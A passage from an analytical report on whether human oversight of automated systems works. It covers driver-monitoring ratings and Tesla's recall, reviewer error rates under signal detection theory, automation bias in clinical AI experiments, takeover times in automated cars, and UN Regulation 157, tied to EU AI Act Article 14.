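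IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports similar results for a different car. In this study, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. Software updates during the project split them into three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the updated attention reminders, did not, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not tell whether the updates made any difference, partly because they had also changed how they recruited drivers.

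IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier study of Pilot Assist, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month. David Harkey, the institute's president, blamed the training the cars provide, saying that people who are taught that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do that.

### How the systems scored

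IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial driving automation in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of 14 systems from nine carmakers, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Engineers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down and let go of the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. They then timed the warnings and checked whether the car eventually slowed, called for help and refused to restart the automation.

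IIHS rated no system good at driver monitoring. It rated two acceptable, four marginal and eight poor, including both Tesla systems, which ran software from before the December 2023 recall. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, yet it scored poorly on monitoring, which shows that a system can respond strictly to inattention and still be bad at detecting it.

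Ford received the two acceptable scores for monitoring, one of them for BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E, the system and model in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. BlueCruise alerted the driver immediately when testers covered the lens or the driver's face, but it did not detect that the driver's hands were full. Covering the lens is a reasonable test of deliberate cheating, but it does not test for what the San Antonio driver did, which was to leave the camera uncovered and keep glancing up.

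### Recall 23V-838

Tesla's December 2023 recall was a large attempt to repair driver monitoring after the fact. It covered every version of Autosteer before the fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, in which case an accidental steering override also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably;
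- stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches on Autopilot;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, as of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025. This rate only counts vehicles that received the remedy, so it is not evidence that drivers became more attentive.

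In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites preliminary test results and crashes that happened after the update. When the cabin camera was obscured, NHTSA's test centre could not identify any difference in how the warnings began between the old and new software. The single-pull option was off by default in cars updated in the field, and testers found that a driver could change the setting while driving.

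NHTSA counted 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six losses of traction and five inadvertent overrides. All three types of crash from the Autopilot inquiry had therefore continued, but it is harder to judge whether they had become less common. The agency had sorted 216 crashes into the same categories for the year to August 2023. That was a faster pace, but the count of 20 was preliminary and cars received the update gradually.

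NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the fix, counts of warnings and suspensions, and any tests with human participants. It also asked why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, including one to reduce hydroplaning crashes. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that there is no public version of Tesla's first response because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded RQ24009 by late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

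Concern about cabin cameras resurfaced in September 2026, when Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the camera is obstructed or when drivers use hats or sunglasses to defeat it. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos don't show how common this is, but they suggest that some drivers can still stay disengaged for a long time.

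### The same checks in an office

A manager in a benefits office has the same problem as a carmaker, because nobody can observe whether a caseworker thought about a file. Software can, however, record how long the file was open, how often the caseworker overrode the recommendation, whether they clicked to confirm a review, and what they wrote in the log.

In a hypothetical example, a caseworker reviews 400 of a program's recommendations in a month, and 20 of them are wrong because the program used an out-of-date income figure. The correct figure is in a separate wage database that the caseworker rarely opens. The caseworker overrides 20 recommendations, mostly because they seem harsh, but only two of those are wrong.

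| Record | What the manager sees | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Six minutes on average | Most of the time went on retyping details into another system |
| Override rate | 5%, equal to the program's error rate | Two overrides fixed errors and 18 replaced correct recommendations |
| Sign-off clicks | 400 out of 400 | The software would not open the next file without a click |
| Log entries | A written reason for every decision | The reasons matched the file, which contained the wrong income |

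The caseworker catches 10% of the program's errors, which leaves 18, and adds 18 more. The office therefore issues 36 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if there were no reviewer, and none of the records show a problem.

Targets would probably make the records less reliable. If the manager sets a minimum of four minutes per file, staff can leave files open while they do something else, much as the Tesla drivers learned when to nudge the wheel. A target for overrides is worse, because staff can meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

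There is still a good case for keeping these checks as a minimum, because failing one is much stronger evidence of poor oversight than passing one is of good oversight. A caseworker who approves 400 files at three seconds each cannot have read them, and a driver who has looked away from the road for half a minute is not supervising the car. The checks are also cheap to run, cover every case and work even when nobody knows the right answer. Measuring the hit rate requires cases where someone knows the right answer, such as seeded errors (known mistakes placed among the real files).

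Records are also useful after a failure. The NTSB could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's last five seconds only because Ford's monitoring system had recorded them. If an office keeps its timestamps, overrides and logs, an investigator can at least see which files the caseworker opened before a wrong decision.

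## Whether an overseer can see that an AI output is wrong

An overseer with the power to reject an output still has to know which outputs to reject. Points (a) to (c) of Article 14(4) address this by requiring that the overseer be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on people reliably telling wrong outputs from right ones. They propose studying this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people distinguish a signal from noise.

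### When review reduces errors

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias, while an override count reflects both. Sensitivity is how well a person can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the person calls something an error, given the evidence. A suspicious caseworker and a trusting one can have the same sensitivity, but the suspicious one will catch more errors and also reject more correct outputs.

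Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of all outputs that are wrong. Suppose the system makes yes-or-no decisions, and that rejecting one always replaces it with its opposite. Review then fixes a share pH of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − p)F. It lowers the total number of errors only when

pH > (1 − p)F

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 decisions, 2% of them wrong, and catches 55% of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the correct ones. The overseer fixes 110 of the 200 errors but rejects 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, so total errors rise from 200 to 384. The table keeps the hit rate at 55% and varies the false-alarm rate.

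| False-alarm rate | Errors fixed | Errors added | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 110 | 49 | 139 |
| 1.0% | 110 | 98 | 188 |
| 1.12% | 110 | 110 | 200 |
| 2.0% | 110 | 196 | 286 |
| 3.0% | 110 | 294 | 384 |

The break-even false-alarm rate is about 1.1%. At 3%, even an overseer who caught every error would increase the number of mistakes from 200 to 294.

The same overseer reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 5.2%. At 10%, the overseer cuts errors from 1,000 to 720. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI errors, writes that the human capability behind Article 14 "decays precisely when the system is good". But even an overseer whose skill never decays can go from useful to harmful as the system improves.

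Asking this overseer to be slower to reject outputs would help less than one might expect. In the usual version of the theory, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and here it is about 2.0. If the overseer demands more evidence at the same sensitivity, both false alarms and hits fall. The best balance is a hit rate of about 17% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%, which fixes 35 errors, adds 16 and leaves 181 in total. The overseer would need better information or more skill to do much better.

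The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. If the system's errors are mostly wrongful refusals of benefit and the overseer's are mostly small overpayments, review at the original rates is worthwhile once a refusal does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an overpayment. An office could also send rejected outputs to a second person instead of reversing them. If that person judged 90% of the 404 rejected cases correctly, about 130 errors would remain. Article 14 doesn't require this second check outside remote biometric identification. Unnecessary interventions matter less for drivers, since taking over from a car that was about to brake anyway usually does no harm.

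### Experiments on people reviewing AI output

Review helped in one of the more informative experiments. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break between rounds. The researchers randomised which round came first.

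Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The published breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings shows that the AI alone was wrong in about 9.1% of them. Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those cases (H). Where the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis in only 0.7% of cases (F), far below the break-even rate of 6.7%. Review therefore cut the number of wrong diagnoses from roughly 730 to 290.

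The same data also show a good deal of automation bias. In 132 readings, the AI was wrong and the clinician, who had diagnosed the same scan correctly unaided, agreed with it or otherwise erred. Bauer cites these readings, 45.5% of the clinicians' remaining mistakes, as a failure that Article 14(4)(b) addresses but cannot prevent. That percentage overstates the problem, because total mistakes fell from about 1,020 without the AI to 290 with it. A more useful measure is how often seeing a wrong AI answer turned a correct diagnosis into a mistake, which was in about 24% of roughly 560 readings.

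The conditions were favourable for spotting a wrong output. Most of these clinicians could diagnose the injury from the scan themselves, usually in well under half a minute, and they had only one question to answer. A caseworker whose file contains the wrong income has no independent evidence on the screen to check the output against. The experiment also took place outside normal clinical work, where a doctor would examine the patient and have other things to look for.

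Reviewers did much worse in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
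|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group responded correctly to fewer than half of the planted errors. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also probably much higher than a hospital would tolerate. Still, someone who receives a bad suggestion after a run of good ones is in a similar position to a driver whose car has braked correctly hundreds of times.

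An incorrect AI answer may mislead radiologists before they weigh any evidence, by affecting where they look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. Readers also fixated less often and for less time when reviewing those cases.

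Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, found that how thoroughly people checked an AI system's output also affected the quality of their decisions when screening job applicants. But the evidence does not support a general conclusion about human review. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed research on AI tools for clinicians and found that the tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes don't, often for unclear reasons. One difference between the two imaging experiments described here is that Wang's team told clinicians how reliable the AI was and showed them examples of its mistakes, whereas Dratsch's team deliberately built up trust before planting errors.

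### Errors that no single case reveals

In the mammography studies, the evidence was on the image, and in most of the Autopilot frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was in plain view. Someone who looked carefully had a chance of catching the error. An overseer cannot detect other kinds of error by examining the individual case, however carefully. Discrimination is the main example.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its system for choosing interview candidates selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the stated standard. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a system that treated everyone alike would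 often produce a gap this large by chance. If the system had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. An overseer who reads twenty applications cannot tell these two situations apart, and each rejection may look reasonable on its own.

Signal detection theory can also describe this task, but the overseer now judges a batch of decisions, and somebody has to define what makes a batch wrong. Langer and colleagues accept that an analysis of unfairness must begin by choosing a standard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer protecting fundamental rights need not accept the provider's 80% figure and should look to EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. Two competent overseers could therefore look at the same numbers and disagree about whether there was an error.

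Researchers also know little about how well people detect discrimination even when they have a standard to apply. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (Jakob et al., 2026) says that earlier work mostly speculated about the roles of sensitivity and response bias, and describes its own measurements as a first step beyond speculation.

The driving record is of limited help with errors that can't be seen in a single file. A driver who misses a truck finds out immediately, whereas an office can discriminate for years without any caseworker seeing a file that looks wrong. Someone who has the data and compares outcomes across groups every month is best placed to notice. Article 14 doesn't prevent an organisation from giving an overseer that job, but a rule that a human must review every file doesn't require anyone to make the comparison.

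### The duty to enable awareness of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) responds to automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments and said that overcoming the bias would require safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training. The Act's recitals no longer contain that passage.

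Awareness is a state of mind, which could make point (b) difficult to enforce, though criminal courts regularly establish intent. A provider might also argue that it only had to *enable* awareness, and did so with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a notification requirement. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning whose effect nobody has checked does not meet that standard. On their reading, evidence that overseers succumbed to the bias could help to prove a breach, for which the Act provides substantial fines.

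That evidence would be hard to obtain. A caseworker who approves one bad recommendation may have deferred to the program, or may have read the file carefully and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and that re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Wang's team could identify 132 cases of automation bias only because every clinician had also diagnosed every scan without the AI and the researchers had reliable diagnoses for comparison. Few offices have either, and for some decisions, including court judgments, no independent correct answer exists.

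Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had been told about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. This is probably the most practical approach, although the hypothetical caseworker who caught only 10% of the program's errors had normal time stamps.

Even a provider that complied in full might not reduce the bias. Before the knee experiment, Wang and colleagues told clinicians how the AI had performed in earlier tests, showed them examples of correct and incorrect diagnoses, and stressed that they should not rely on it completely. Each diagnosis came with a confidence level and a coloured indicator. Yet the AI misled clinicians most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. In interviews afterwards, clinicians acknowledged that the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them. The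 study had no group without warnings, so it cannot show how much the warnings helped, but it does show that people can know about the bias and fail to recognise it in their own decisions.

A warning can also make an overseer too suspicious. Consider the earlier overseer, who catches 55% of errors and rejects 3% of correct outputs. If a warning raises the hit rate to 65% without making this person any better at telling right from wrong, the false-alarm rate rises to about 5.2%. The overseer now fixes 130 errors but adds about 515, and the total number of errors left after review rises from 384 to 585. An auditor who tested only whether overseers caught more of the system's mistakes would count this as an improvement.

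Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that point (b) gives providers an incentive to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect, while the harm from overriding a correct decision falls on the deployer and the people the decision affects. They suggest this could reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate some human error so that power does not shift to machines. That choice is defensible, but it fits poorly with Article 14's stated aim of minimising risk.

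The focus on awareness also leaves out measures that may reduce automation bias without making people more aware of it. A lighter workload can do this, but the deployer controls workload, and point (b) addresses the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms that are more accurate than people. This would at least stop an organisation from relying on a warning that research had shown to be useless, though it would not settle what to do where research is limited.

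### Explanations and interface design

In a large experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI was systematically biased. The experiment tested an argument that defenders of human oversight can make, that people miss errors because systems give them only an answer, and that a system which showed its reasoning would be easier to check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians in 13 US states judged nine short case descriptions of hospital patients. The biased AI reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations based on the images raised it to 63.9%, still below the baseline.

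*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work with similar results. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make joint decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. If an explanation makes people accept more outputs, whether good or bad, it changes their response bias without improving their sensitivity.

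Noticing a problem does not guarantee a better decision either. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which an explanation helped people spot a biased algorithm, but their decisions did not improve on average. An overseer who knows that a system is unreliable still has to work out which outputs to change and what to change them to.

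An explanation could in principle be more useful to an overseer for detecting discrimination, because it can show a pattern that no single file reveals. Daish and colleagues tested this in a parole task with 48 people who had no special expertise. Participants made parole decisions without help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations against the real outcomes so that the AI was right half the time.

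Overall accuracy barely changed, at 60.2%, 59.4% and 59.8%. But the average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without help to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. Daish and colleagues attribute the fairer decisions to the explanations.

The design makes that conclusion doubtful, because participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions. With 8 decisions, a participant saw only four candidates from each group, so one extra mistake shifted their score for that group by 25 points, and large gaps could appear without any bias. A participant who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, by chance. The reported gaps shrink in nearly the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged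 that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but a repeat with equal numbers would be far more convincing. The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45% to 63%, though this measure is unstable with so few decisions per person.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Explanations may disappoint so often because they provide only knowledge, and a tired or bored reviewer may not read them.

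Motivation was a problem even in a short exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Twelve psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, and a search for known weaknesses will miss new ones. But the participants' preference makes sense, because a reviewer who concentrates on the outputs most likely to be wrong faces a higher error rate, p, which makes the same skill more useful.

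A more radical design withholds the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if clinicians had read 16 of the 200 knee scans without seeing the AI's diagnosis. The AI would have misled them in 77 readings instead of 132, a 41.7% drop, while the number of readings in which it corrected them would have fallen by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would have dropped from 290 to 265. They simulated this by reusing the clinicians' unaided answers and fitted the cut-offs to the same data, so the real benefit could be smaller.

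*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of review articles, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked. Individual experiments have tested some remedies. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) has since tested withholding answers more broadly, though again only in simulation. It found that withholding doubtful predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but that showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate. An organisation would therefore need to know how accurate its overseers are without the AI before choosing between the two designs.

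## Whether an overseer can stop the system in time

An overseer who spots a wrong output still has to act before it does harm. Article 14(4) provides the powers to reject or reverse an output (point (d)) and to halt the system "in a safe state" (point (e)). The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets no time within which the overseer must be able to use these powers and does not define a safe state.

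An override works when a person has to act on the output before it takes effect, as with a recommended refusal on a caseworker's screen. A stop button is for a system that acts by itself. Reversal comes after the event, so it depends on whether anyone can undo the effect. Nobody can undo a collision, but an office can still pay a benefit that it wrongly withheld.

A Level 2 car would satisfy the stop-button item on Langer and colleagues' sample checklist, because pressing the brake switches the system off. Yet among the Autopilot drivers whose responses investigators could identify, most braked in the last second or not at all.

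### The time-budget condition

A power to stop the system prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

A driver whose car is approaching a stopped truck has to look up and notice the truck, understand that the car is not going to brake, choose between braking and steering, and move a foot or a hand. With five seconds' warning at 110 kilometres an hour, the driver has about 2.8 seconds to do all of this.

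These steps can overlap. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles on drivers taking over from automation in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*. They describe physical, visual and mental preparation as happening at the same time, so a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. The total time depends on the slowest process, and adding up the times for each step can overstate it. A clearer display would not much help the driver in one of their examples, who is eating and may decide what to do before finding somewhere to put the food.

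The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the driver must also do the right thing. Takeover researchers usually measure the time budget up to the collision, or to the point where the automation reaches its limit. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car needs about as much distance to brake as it travels in two seconds, so a "seven-second budget" leaves the driver about five seconds before braking must begin.

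### How long drivers take to resume control

For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take back control of a simulated car when there was no emergency. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them. They were travelling at 70 miles an hour and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

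Nothing called for haste, so the 25.7 seconds does not show how fast that person could have reacted. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, stress the difference between being able to take over quickly and having a reason to. They collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

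People take longer to take over when they have more time. McDonald's team found that each extra second of time budget added about 0.27 seconds to the average takeover time, which left roughly three-quarters of that second as margin.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model of what makes drivers slower to take over. Its baseline is a driver in a Level 3 or higher car who is looking at something other than the road, hears a request to take over and faces an immediate risk of collision. The driver is not holding a device and has no other traffic to consider. Each other row changes one of these conditions.

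| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 seconds |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 seconds |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

The Level 2 figure describes drivers who hear a request to take over, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Practice also improved the results. Drivers reacted about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition. A motorist whose car fails for the first time after months of use has had no such practice.

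A more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), found recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. It also cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. Times measured in simulators may be longer or shorter than those on the road.

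### The slowest drivers

Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on the slowest responses. Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, which an average obscures. The average and the spread also rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver tends to lengthen the tail.

In one experiment that Liang's team tabulates, young drivers having a phone conversation in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. They were travelling at 120 kilometres an hour with seven seconds until impact, so they had about 4.6 seconds to start braking if they were to stop in time by braking alone. The average driver had almost a second to spare, but if the individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 19% of drivers would brake too late to stop, and nearly 2% would not react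 before impact. Some of the late drivers could still steer around the obstacle.

Even this calculation leaves out the worst cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say this is one reason their analysis cannot show what time budget is safe.

### First reaction and stable control

Most of these studies stop timing at the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. The driver may still be far from controlling the car at that point.

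Liang and colleagues took ten experiments and subtracted the drivers' takeover times from the time budgets that the researchers recommended. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average of 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended budget came after the driver's first reaction. The six seconds is only a rough guide because the experiments used different standards for a good outcome. A separate experiment they describe tested three to six seconds of time left after takeover, and four was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' preset limit.

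*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. The paper also cites other researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever regain stable control in certain situations, and who recommended that the car stop itself without asking the driver.

A fast reaction can be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely. Eriksson warned that a seven-second lead time for a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there was no danger to avoid. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

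The same gap exists in office work. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation still has to work out the claimant's correct award, which may take far longer than seeing that the first figure was wrong.

### Experiments give a warning, but a missed hazard does not

Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions in which the car asked the driver to take over, and only 34 cover takeovers without a request. A Level 2 system that fails to detect a truck cannot warn the driver about it. McDonald and colleagues call this a silent failure, and it is the most relevant case for the driving record.

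The 34 without a request average 2.40 seconds, against 2.75 for those with one, but the two groups are hard to compare. Experiments that included a request also tended to simulate higher levels of automation, which came with longer time budgets and more distracting tasks. When researchers varied only the request within a single experiment, drivers were about 0.58 seconds faster with one.

That difference probably understates the value of a warning on the road. In the experiments without a request, researchers measured takeover time from a critical event, and participants knew they were being watched. An average takeover time also excludes any driver who never responds. On the road, a driver can take as long to notice a hazard as they spend looking away. Someone who looks down for three seconds just as the truck appears has used all 2.8 available seconds before starting to react.

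*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology. Its conditions were typical of such experiments and far from those of a commute. The researchers told participants what the system could and couldn't do, then put each of them through nine takeovers. Every request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, when the car, at 100 kilometres an hour, was seven seconds from a crash scene. Participants did a memory task while they waited. This design is sensible for studying how people respond to a request, but it reveals little about drivers whose cars have braked correctly every day for months.

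Warnings can also come too late to use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles at the limits of what their systems could handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would have had about a fifth of the time drivers take, on average, to take over.

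### How UN Regulation 157 writes a time budget into law

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is an example of a rule designed around the time a person needs to take over. It sets approval requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which do all of the driving at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. These are in effect Level 3 systems. The UN treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation, which entered into force in January 2021.

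When the system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand". The sequence is as follows:

- At the start, the car shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in displays.
- Within four seconds, the warning must escalate and, if the car is moving, include vibration.
- If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
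- Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start.

The car keeps driving during the ten seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop by itself before reaching it. At a steady 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to brake at the normal limit, so the demand has to come more than half a kilometre ahead.

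Sudden hazards leave less time than that. A system approved for 130 kilometres an hour must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, about four seconds away at that speed. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle the hazard itself, with full emergency braking if necessary.

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. It would not have been enough for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, but the car stops if nobody responds. The system must also keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. It issues a transition demand if its warnings go unanswered for 15 seconds.

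The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of power or brakes. The car may then begin stopping at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements. A prompt human response could still matter a great deal then.

Article 14 has no equivalent to the ten-second rule. It requires that an overseer be able to intervene, but does not specify what the system must do if the overseer fails to intervene. For a fast system, this default behavior probably matters more than a stop button.

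### When an override is discouraged or dangerous

Autopilot made steering overrides harder and riskier than necessary. Autosteer resisted manual steering and switched off if the driver persisted, while cruise control kept the car moving. A driver should be able to steer wider around a pothole without a struggle.

NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which the driver inadvertently overrode the system. In some, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cross the override threshold, and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, intermittent steering was enough to change the car's heading. Usually a single car ran off the road. The 55 crashes that NHTSA studied closely caused one injury and no deaths, far less harm than the frontal collisions.

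In these crashes, the driver usually had less than five seconds after the override to notice that the car was no longer steering, even though an override is supposed to be the last step in the time-budget condition. NHTSA blames both disengaged drivers and the system's design, which seems right, since an attentive driver would usually feel the car begin to drift.

Regulation 157 guards against this failure. A steering input counts as an override only if it exceeds a set force and duration, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. When the system switches off, it may not hand over automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. The regulation does not govern Level 2 systems like Autopilot, but under that rule, cruise control could not have stayed on after Autosteer switched off.

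In the June 2026 crash into a house in Texas, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. Campbell reported the NTSB's finding that the driver overrode the system. That finding shows who was controlling the car's speed, but not why the driver pressed the pedal or whether the automation would have avoided the house. The crash is a harder case for point (e) of Article 14(4) because the override took effect. Point (e) is about making intervention possible and does not address interventions that cause harm.

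Under Regulation 157, the driver may override the system with the accelerator, but not in a way that makes the system breach the regulation's other requirements. If the car detects an imminent collision risk caused by the driver's input, it may reduce or suppress that input, and it must record doing so.

This lets the car overrule the driver, which many supporters of human oversight would dislike. The regulation permits suppression but does not require it. Suppression could prevent some deaths caused by drivers pressing the wrong pedal, but it could also block a driver who is swerving to avoid something the sensors have missed. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how often the car is right when it and the driver disagree, which will vary by system.

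### What a safe state could mean

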